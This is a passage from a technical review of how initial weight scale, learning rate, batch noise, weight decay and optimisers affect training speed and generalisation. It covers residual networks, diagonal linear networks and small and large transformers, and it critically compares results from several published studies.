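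A standard, well-tuned recipe removed the dependence on initial scale. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay of 0.0005, data augmentation and batches of 128, test accuracy was 94.2% from both $\sigma_w=0.1$ and $\sigma_w=2.5$, the only two scales compared. With batches of 16, some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered, which Das and colleagues attribute to the high learning rate.

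The tuned recipe needed about 166 epochs to reach 99.5% training accuracy from either initial scale, while plain SGD from the smallest weights needed 11. Augmentation makes the training images harder to fit, and a high learning rate delays the final fit. Speed and accuracy still conflict in this comparison, but the initial weights don't cause the conflict.

At the original learning rate and a batch size of 128, augmentation alone reduced initialisation memory only from 26.5 to 18.9 points. Combining augmentation with layer normalisation in place of batch normalisation reduced it to 15.2. Part of the remaining gap comes from unfinished training, since the augmented batch-normalised networks with the largest initial weights reached only 76% training accuracy.

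### Deeper residual networks

Under SGD, the deeper networks became gradually worse at fitting the data as the initial weights grew. With batches of 128, the 110-layer network reached 99.5% training accuracy after 48 epochs at $\sigma_w=0.1$, 109 at 0.5 and 237 at 1. At 1.8 and 2.5, it did not reach that accuracy within the 300 epochs. Between the smallest and the largest scale, the 56-layer network's test accuracy fell from 71.3% to 47.1%, and its training accuracy fell from 82% to 61%.

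Initialisation memory was slightly lower in these networks than in the nine-layer one, at 24.2 points for 56 layers and 20.4 for 110. The deeper networks were less accurate at every scale, so the lower memory is not a sign of better generalisation. Das and colleagues warn that depth was not the only difference. The deeper networks averaged each feature over the image before the output, whereas the nine-layer one took its maximum. When they gave the nine-layer network average pooling, it too failed to fit all the images when started from large weights, although it remained more accurate than the 56-layer one. The 56-layer network also had fewer weights than the nine-layer one, 0.86 million compared with 6.58 million.

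### Three clocks

To explain why more epochs did not help, Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of time. They propose three others, which they derive from a model with two weights, $\hat y=ab$, and a target of 1. With squared error, let $g=2(ab-1)$. A gradient step then changes the weights to

$$a' = a-\eta g b, \qquad b' = b-\eta g a.$$

Squaring and subtracting gives

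$$a'^2-b'^2 = (1-\eta^2g^2)\,(a^2-b^2).$$

If the steps are infinitely small, the imbalance $D=a^2-b^2$ never changes, as in the two-layer networks of Saxe and colleagues. The final weights must also satisfy $ab=1$, so the imbalance determines their squared length,

$$a^2+b^2=\sqrt{D^2+4}.$$

From $a=1$ and $b=6$, the imbalance is −35, and training with tiny steps ends near $a=0.17$ and $b=5.9$. A balanced start would have led to $a=b=1$. Both solutions give the right output, but the weights in the first are still unbalanced because of where they started.

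Finite steps reduce the imbalance. At the first step $g=10$, so a learning rate of 0.01 shrinks the imbalance by 1%, and after 20 steps it is still close to −35. With a learning rate of 0.04, the first three steps take the imbalance from −35 to −29.4, −14.7 and then −3.7, while the output jumps back and forth across the target. The imbalance ends near −3.

With small batches, $g$ also varies from batch to batch. This variation adds an amount proportional to $1/b$ to the average of $g^2$, where $b$ now stands for the batch size. Over $K$ steps, its effect on the imbalance grows with

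$$\frac{K\eta^2}{b}.$$

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies both weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so the imbalance shrinks as $e^{-2K\eta\lambda}$. The relevant measure is therefore $K\eta\lambda$. If an adaptive optimiser such as Adam uses step sizes of $\eta p$ for $a$ and $\eta q$ for $b$, the imbalance changes by about $-2\eta\,g\,ab\,(p-q)$ per step. This change is proportional to $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$, so the relevant measure for these optimisers is $K\eta$.

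The main experiment takes about 94,000 steps with batches of 128. If we ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate, the noise clock $K\eta^2/b$ reaches only 0.0007, while Adam's clock $K\eta$ reaches 94. The table compares the noise clock with the measured initialisation memory for SGD without a penalty.

| Learning rate | Batch size | $K\eta^2/b$ | Initialisation memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
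| 0.001 | 16 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 470 | 4.5 |

Settings with similar clock values have similar initialisation memory, even when their learning rates differ tenfold. This holds about as well for the weight-decay clock, $K\eta\lambda$. With batches of 128, initialisation memory was 18.5 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 0.01, and 17.4 points at a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.001. Both settings give $K\eta\lambda=0.94$, at which 15% of the imbalance would remain in the two-weight model. At $K\eta\lambda=4.7$, less than 0.01% would remain, and the measured initialisation memory was 0.9 points.

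The 5,000-epoch run with batches of 16 fits less well. Its noise clock reached 0.8, about 17 times the value after 300 epochs, but initialisation memory fell by only one point. A likely reason is that the clock is calculated as if gradient noise were constant. Once a network has fitted every training image, the gradients from all batches are small, and further steps erase very little of the initialisation.

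Full-batch Adam had a similar problem in the two-weight model. Its gradient vanished when the output reached the target, and the imbalance stopped changing at about −27. When Das and colleagues used small batches with conflicting targets, the gradients stayed nonzero and Adam brought the imbalance close to zero within 200,000 steps.

Das and colleagues call the three formulas organising principles rather than theorems about real networks. The two-weight model does not show that the imbalance always shrinks, and it implies nothing about test accuracy. Li and colleagues' theory of normalised layers independently supports the weight-decay clock, because in that theory the influence of the starting length also fades exponentially in $\eta\lambda t$. The experiments cover only batch-normalised and layer-normalised residual networks on CIFAR-10, and they change the weights of all layers together.

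### Gradient noise as a smaller initial scale

In diagonal linear networks, the imbalance does affect predictions, because a smaller initial weight $a$ favours solutions that use few inputs. Woodworth and colleagues proved this for smooth training on the full dataset. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, added the noise of SGD, which they modelled as a continuous random process. They proved that, with high probability, the network finds the solution that noiseless training would have reached from a smaller initial weight,

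$$a_\infty = a\,\exp\left(-2\eta c\int_0^\infty L(t)\,dt\right),$$

where $L(t)$ is the training loss at time $t$ and $c$ is the mean square of the input in question.

The integral is the area under the loss curve, so a loss that falls more slowly gives a smaller effective initial weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, a mean square of 1 and an area of 20, the exponent is −2, and an initial weight of 0.1 acts like one of 0.014. Once the loss is close to zero, the area barely grows, so extra epochs have almost no further effect.

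In their simulations, they trained the network on 40 examples of a rule that used 5 of 100 inputs. SGD's solutions generalised better than those of full-batch gradient descent. To check the formula, they ran SGD from $a=0.01$, calculated $a_\infty$ from its loss curve, and started full-batch gradient descent from $a_\infty$. Both runs ended at nearly the same solution after a similar number of steps. Each SGD step uses one example instead of 40, so in this problem the noise in SGD gave the benefit of a smaller start with far less computation.

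Noise helps less when the initial weights are very large. Pesme and colleagues observed that the area under the loss curve then approaches zero, so $a_\infty$ stays close to $a$ and the solution remains lazy. Adding artificial noise to the training labels strengthens the effect of the noise, because it works like a loss that never falls below a certain level. Too much label noise slows training considerably or prevents convergence.

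### Large steps with and without noise

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result for training with finite steps. Each input has its own pair of weights. Every step multiplies that pair's imbalance by $1-\eta^2g^2$, as in the two-weight model, but $g$ is now the slope of the loss with respect to that input's coefficient. Larger steps therefore reduce the effective initial scale even without noise. For random inputs centred on zero, the logarithm of this scale falls by a total amount proportional to $\eta/b$, if the learning rate is below a certain limit.

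A smaller effective scale does not always lead to better generalisation, because it can shrink by different amounts for different inputs. In their simulations, with 20 examples and 30 inputs of which 3 mattered, larger steps improved the solutions of SGD but made those of full-batch gradient descent worse. Full-batch gradients are largest for the inputs that matter, so the effective scale falls most for exactly those inputs. When the scales are small, the network finds the solution with the lowest value of

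$$\sum_i \ln\!\left(\frac1{a_i}\right)|\beta_i|,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient of input $i$ and $a_i$ its effective initial weight.

Consider again a single training example with inputs $(1, 0.5)$ and right answer 1. If both effective weights are 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 for using the first input alone and 4.6 for using the second alone, because the second input needs a coefficient of 2. If the first effective weight falls to 0.001 while the other stays at 0.1, the penalty for using the first input rises to 6.9, and training favours the second input. Single-example SGD spreads the gradients much more evenly over the inputs, so the effective weights shrink together and the preference for sparse solutions becomes stronger.

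*Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favourable result for large steps without noise. If the average input is not zero, large steps can move gradient descent from lazy to rich solutions even when infinitely small steps would leave it in the lazy regime. The proof depends on which solutions are stable. In the two-weight model, the curvature of the error at a solution is $2(a^2+b^2)$, and gradient descent can settle there only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$. A learning rate of 0.04 therefore rules out every solution with $a^2+b^2$ above 25, including the one that small steps reach from $(1, 6)$.

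In a diagonal network, the same kind of limit bounds a weighted sum of the absolute coefficients. Even and colleagues show that the weights in such a sum can favour the wrong inputs, so the two results are compatible. They also studied inputs centred on zero, to which the favourable result does not apply.

Later work also separates the effect of step size from that of noise. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites evidence that large steps may not produce sparse solutions without noise. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) finds that larger steps make deeper diagonal networks converge faster. A higher learning rate within the stable range can therefore speed up training and, when gradients are noisy, improve generalisation.

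Near or beyond the edge of stability, larger steps slow the fall in the loss. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that this delay is useful. They illustrate it with a single weight $\theta$ whose square should equal 1 and the update

$$\theta' = \theta+\eta\,\theta\,(1-\theta^2).$$

With $\eta=1.2$, the weight ends up jumping between about 0.73 and 1.14 without settling. When the loss of a larger network stops falling in this way, the gradient noise stays strong. Earlier theory shows that, in diagonal networks, this noise drives the unnecessary coefficients exponentially towards zero while the useful ones fluctuate around their correct values. Lowering the learning rate then lets the network fit the data exactly using only the few inputs that remain.

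Andriushchenko and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay but without momentum or augmentation. The test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and its schedule. Keeping the learning rate high for longer improved generalisation, even though the training loss did not fall in the meantime. This trade-off between speed and generalisation comes from the learning-rate schedule, whatever the initial scale. The team found sparser features in several kinds of network, but their explanation for networks beyond the diagonal model is a conjecture.

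### Faster escape from small weights

Noise, large steps and weight decay make a network with large initial weights behave more like one with small initial weights. Another approach is to start with small weights and use preconditioning to shorten the slow early phase of training. A preconditioner rescales the gradient, in this case according to the current size of the weights.

Suppose a network has to reconstruct a matrix as the product of a smaller matrix and its transpose. A pattern of strength $s$ then has one number $x$, whose square should reach $s$. Gradient descent and a preconditioned version change it by

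$$\eta\,x\,(s-x^2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\,\frac{x\,(s-x^2)}{x^2+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small damping constant that prevents division by zero.

If the matrix has one pattern of strength 1 and another of strength 0.01, gradient descent needs a learning rate below 1 to be stable at the strong pattern. With a rate of 0.5 and both numbers starting at 0.001, it takes about 920 steps to learn half of the weak pattern. With the same rate and $\lambda=0.01$, the preconditioned version takes 12 steps. The strong pattern overshoots at first but settles within about five steps.

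*The Power of Preconditioning in Overparameterized Low-Rank Matrix Sensing* (2023) analyses a method of this kind, called ScaledGD(λ), for recovering a matrix with few patterns from indirect measurements. It divides training into three phases. The first is short and resembles power iteration, a standard way of finding a matrix's strongest patterns. The second is exponential growth of the signal, and the third is convergence near the solution. The paper also covers noisy measurements and matrices that have only approximately few patterns.

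While $x^2$ is much smaller than $\lambda$, preconditioning acts like raising the learning rate by a factor of $1/\lambda$, and the increase disappears as the weights grow. This works like the large early step in the chain of four weights, except that the size of the weights now determines when it ends. The damping constant $\lambda$ also determines how much of the preference for simple solutions remains. In the example, a pattern of strength 0.0001 grows by only 0.5% per step, so training can stop before the network has learned it. A much smaller $\lambda$ would speed up that pattern too, which helps if it is part of the matrix and harms generalisation if it is noise.

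## Transformers and language models

The experiments on forgetting used image classifiers. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, which reads text as a sequence of tokens. In its attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and the model computes the weights of that average from the tokens. In several small transformers, the initial scale determined what the model learned, even though transformers have skip connections and normalisation layers and people usually train them with Adam or AdamW, all of which suggests that the scale should matter little.

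### Rules and lookup tables

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a small arithmetic task. Four symbols stand for four operations: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each input contains a number followed directly by two symbols, plus six irrelevant numbers. The model has to apply the two operations to the number before the symbols.

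The four symbols form 16 ordered pairs, and 14 of them had correct answers in training. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", the training data gave a wrong answer, $x-6$ instead of $x-10$. The reversed pair, "subtract 8, then subtract 2", never appeared. A model answers $x-10$ for the reversed pair if it has learned each operation separately, and $x-6$ if it has learned pairs as units, ignoring their order.

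The initial weights had standard deviation $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a layer. An exponent $\gamma$ of 0.5 gives the usual variance of $1/n$, and larger exponents give smaller weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.05 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.008 at $\gamma=0.8$. Transformers with two to six layers composed the operations when they started from small weights, and gave the order-blind answer when they started from larger ones. With even larger weights, the deeper models did badly even on pairs they had trained on. A poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain these results, because Zhang and colleagues tried nine rates and kept the best accuracy for each kind of answer.

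Like small initial weights, a higher learning rate and weight decay helped models learn the rule. At $\gamma=0.5$, a three-layer transformer composed the operations more accurately when these two settings were higher.

In a follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2, an early language model architecture, and left both orders of the pair out of training. With the largest initial weights, the model failed on new sequences even when they contained familiar pairs. With smaller weights it handled familiar pairs but not the missing ones, and with the smallest it handled both. An ordinary test set would not distinguish the last two cases.

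The 2024 experiments also measured training speed on PrOntoQA, a dataset of artificial multi-step deductions. One model started at $\gamma=0.5$ with weight decay of 0.01, the other at $\gamma=0.7$ with weight decay of 0.1. With the same amount of data, the model with smaller initial weights fitted its training examples in fewer steps and was more accurate on new ones. This is the opposite of the expected conflict, but the weight decay also differed, so the result does not show that smaller initial weights alone made training faster.

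### Why small weights can favour rules

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by how much the model has to store for each solution. Composing requires only four operations, treating pairs as units requires ten if order does not matter, and memorising every combination of number and pair requires far more. Small initial weights have to grow before the model can fit anything, and in their measurements the main directions of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, grew one after another. This resembles the step-by-step learning of deep linear networks whose weights start near zero.

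The initial scale also determines how attention starts. The model computes a score for each pair of positions from two weight matrices, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the inputs have components of typical size one and both matrices have standard deviation $n^{-\gamma}$, a typical score is about

$$n\cdot n^{-2\gamma} = n^{1-2\gamma}.$$

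With 1,280 inputs, this is about 306 at $\gamma=0.1$, 1 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.0008 at $\gamma=1$. Nearly all the attention goes to one arbitrary token at $\gamma=0.1$, while each position averages everything before it at $\gamma=1$.

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, worked out what such an averaging model learns first. With tiny weights, its predictions are almost uniform over the $V$ possible tokens. The embedding $w_s$ of a token $s$ then changes as

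$$\frac{dw_s}{dt} \approx r_s\left(P_s-\frac1V\right)A,$$

where $r_s$ is proportional to how often the token occurs, $P_s$ is the distribution of right answers in examples that contain it, and $A$ depends on the other weights and is the same for every token. Two equally common tokens with the same answer distribution receive the same push, so at first the model cannot learn to tell them apart.

In their task, the model receives a number from 21 to 120 and two symbols. Ten "reasoning" symbols, numbered 11 to 20, add their own value to the number. Ten "memory" symbols follow no rule, and each combination has a random answer between 21 and 120. All the memory symbols therefore have the same answer distribution, while the distribution for reasoning symbols depends on the symbol. Answers range from 43 to 151 when symbol 11 is present and from 52 to 160 when symbol 20 is present. The embeddings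 of the reasoning symbols separate early in training.

In a two-layer transformer, as expected, smaller initial weights delayed memorisation relative to learning the rule. At $\gamma=0.3$, where the weights started larger, the losses on memory and reasoning symbols fell together, while the loss on unseen combinations of reasoning symbols hardly moved. At $\gamma=0.8$, the reasoning losses, including the loss on unseen combinations, fell much earlier than the memory loss.

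A further test by Yao and colleagues shows that small weights favour something narrower than reasoning. They compared two memory tasks with random answers. In one, the answers came from the same range for every symbol, while in the other the range depended on the number and the symbols. The model learned the second task much faster, although neither had a rule to discover. Small weights help with tokens whose answers have distinctive statistics, which rules often produce.

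Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on a mixture of PrOntoQA and simple children's stories. The loss fell faster on PrOntoQA's deductions than on the stories, and the deductions' token embeddings were more distinct early in training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 against 0.53 for the stories. But this compares two kinds of text rather than two initial scales, and formulaic deductions may be easier to predict at any initial scale.

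### A contrary result

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) tested the idea independently and found that smaller initial weights made learning the rule less reliable. In the task, each of eight symbols stands for a random reordering of 16 items, and the model has to apply two reorderings in succession. The model, a two-layer transformer 64 units wide, was trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and tested on the other 19. There were only 720 training examples, each repeated about 3,600 times.

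Weight decay was essential. Without it, accuracy on new pairs was between 13% and 17% at every initial scale. Ali then trained 12 networks at each of several scales, applying weight decay during a well-chosen part of training. The table gives three of these scales as multiples of the standard $1/\sqrt n$.

| Initial scale | Runs above 50% accuracy on new pairs | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 12 | 64 |
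| 0.7 | 12 of 12 | 85 |
| 1.1 | 12 of 12 | 97 |

Ali explains this with a simplified model that has two routes to the answer. The memorising route stores a separate matrix for each pair and learns at a speed that does not depend on the initial scale. The rule-learning route uses a product of two shared matrices, so its speed is proportional to the square of the scale. Reducing the scale from 1.1 to 0.5 would slow rule learning by a factor of 4.8 without slowing memorisation. This is the familiar delay near a saddle point, but here it harms generalisation because training may end before the model learns the rule. However, the simplified model is a weak basis for the claim because its shared route can only rescale one fixed output for each item and therefore cannot represent the 64 different compositions.

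The equation of Yao and colleagues suggests another explanation. In Ali's training data, each pair of symbols appears with all 16 items, and a reordering produces every item exactly once. All eight symbols therefore have the same answer distribution, like Yao and colleagues' memory symbols, so a model with tiny initial weights cannot distinguish them early in training. In the addition tasks, the answers shift with the symbol. This could explain why small weights helped with addition but not with random reorderings, though this is an untested inference from the two designs. The ranges of scales also differ. Ali's smallest weights in the table are half the standard size, while Zhang and colleagues went down to about a sixth.

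In Ali's experiments, well-timed weight decay gave about 50% accuracy on new pairs in a four-layer model, compared with about 93% in a two-layer model. Ali also tried SCAN, a test in which models translate commands into actions, and left the command "jump" out of all the longer training commands. The model never produced a fully correct sequence, whatever the timing of the weight decay. Zhang and colleagues reported better results on SCAN from smaller weights combined with stronger weight decay, though they left out a different command, "turn left". Ali's experiment does not contradict theirs, because it used only one initial scale.

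### Language models with up to 2.4 billion weights

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), from the same group as the work on addition, make the strongest claim for small weights in real language models in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*. They trained models similar to Meta's Llama to predict the next token, using 600 billion tokens for a model with 0.9 billion weights and one trillion tokens for a model with 2.4 billion weights. They then fine-tuned them on example tasks. The table gives average scores on 15 tests and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

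| Model | Initial standard deviation | Weight decay | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.022 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
| 0.9 billion | 0.0005 | 1 | 40.8 | 40.2 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.018 | 0.1 | 47.5 | 52.8 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.009 | 1 | 50.9 | 63.8 |

Each comparison changes both the initial weights and the weight decay. In the larger model, the initial weights were only halved, while the weight decay rose tenfold. Before fine-tuning, the larger model gained about three points and the smaller one only 0.9. Hang and colleagues suggest that the smaller gain may be due to lower-quality training text.

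Their experiments with 180 million weights and 40 billion tokens separate the two changes. The next table gives average scores on eight tests.

| Exponent $\gamma$ | Initial standard deviation | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 35.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.0033 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
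| 1.0 | 0.0008 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 35.2 |

With a weight decay of 0.1, making the initial weights 36 times smaller than the standard scale adds half a point. Keeping the standard scale and raising the weight decay to 1 instead adds 3.3 points, and the initial scale then makes almost no difference. Models with the strongest weight decay also ended with similar weight norms whatever their initial scale. Weight decay accounts for most of the improvement at this model size, and probably for much of it in the larger models too.

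At 2.4 billion parameters, very small initial weights, with a standard deviation of 0.0003, caused the training loss to jump upwards repeatedly. The final average was 50.4, slightly below the 50.9 from the moderate initialisation. Hang and colleagues note that small initialisation "may yield slower training", but they did not report how long models took to reach a given loss, so the study does not show whether small initial weights slowed training.

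They also compared the $1/\sqrt n$ rule with a fixed standard deviation of 0.02 in short runs on one billion tokens, with weight decay of 0.1 in both cases. The fixed value gave a lower test loss in small models and a higher one in large models. In the largest model, which has 800 million weights, the rule gives the hidden layers a standard deviation of 0.023, close to the fixed value, so the difference in loss may come from the embedding matrix. That matrix has as many inputs as there are tokens in the vocabulary, so the rule makes its initial weights much smaller than 0.02.

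### What pretraining changes

Four features of large-scale training weaken the original conflict between fast training and good generalisation: normalisation and Adam, which mainly affect speed, and weight decay and the amount of data, which mainly affect generalisation.

Normalisation and skip connections let a deep transformer start away from the saddle point that delays training in plain networks. With CompleteP's rules, the best initial scale stays the same as layers are added. But a layer's weights still matter when its input is normalised. The attention scores calculated above for normalised inputs still range from 0.0008 to 306.

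Adam shortens the remaining delay. At Hang and colleagues' highest learning rate of 0.001, a weight that keeps moving in the same direction grows from 0.0008 to 0.028 in about 27 steps. If the learning rate rises gradually from zero over the first 5,000 steps, this growth takes about 520 steps. Adam may also affect generalisation, since *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* found that Adam largely erased the effect of the initial scale in image classifiers.

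Weight decay removes initial weights that training on the data would otherwise leave unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.01% per step if the weight decay is 0.1, and by 0.1% if it is 1. Without any gradient, an initial weight would fall to about a third of its size in 10,000 steps with the weaker decay and in 1,000 with the stronger. This fits the 180-million-weight experiments, where only the stronger weight decay made the initial scale almost irrelevant.

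The amount of data changes the generalisation half most. In a single pass through the training text, every batch is new to the model. The current weights $w_t$ depend only on earlier batches, so if the batches are independent samples from the same source, the average loss on the next batch is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{batch}}(w_t)\right] = L_{\text{new}}(w_t),$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new text. A model cannot then have a low loss on incoming training batches and a high loss on other text from the same source. Fast training and good generalisation become the same thing, measured by how quickly this one loss falls. A bad initial scale can still slow the fall or lead to a worse final loss, but it cannot produce the perfect memorisation with chance-level test accuracy that image classifiers showed.

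Hang and colleagues trained a 0.9-billion-weight model on 600 billion tokens from a collection of 627 billion, which is close to a single pass and about 670 tokens per weight. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained for 210 epochs on 900,000 sequences. Results from such small, repeated datasets are weak evidence of how much the initial scale affects ordinary next-token prediction in a single pass.

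Even in a single pass over the training data, some directions in weight space receive no gradient. One example is the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the data, unless the model shares that embedding with the output layer. Ali describes exempting embeddings from weight decay as standard practice. With neither a gradient nor weight decay, the embedding keeps its random initial value.

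Missing combinations are a more important exception. In the addition task, even an endless stream of new sequences would never contain the reversed pair, so a model that composes the operations and one that ignores their order would have the same training loss. The initial scale could still affect which of the two models training produces.
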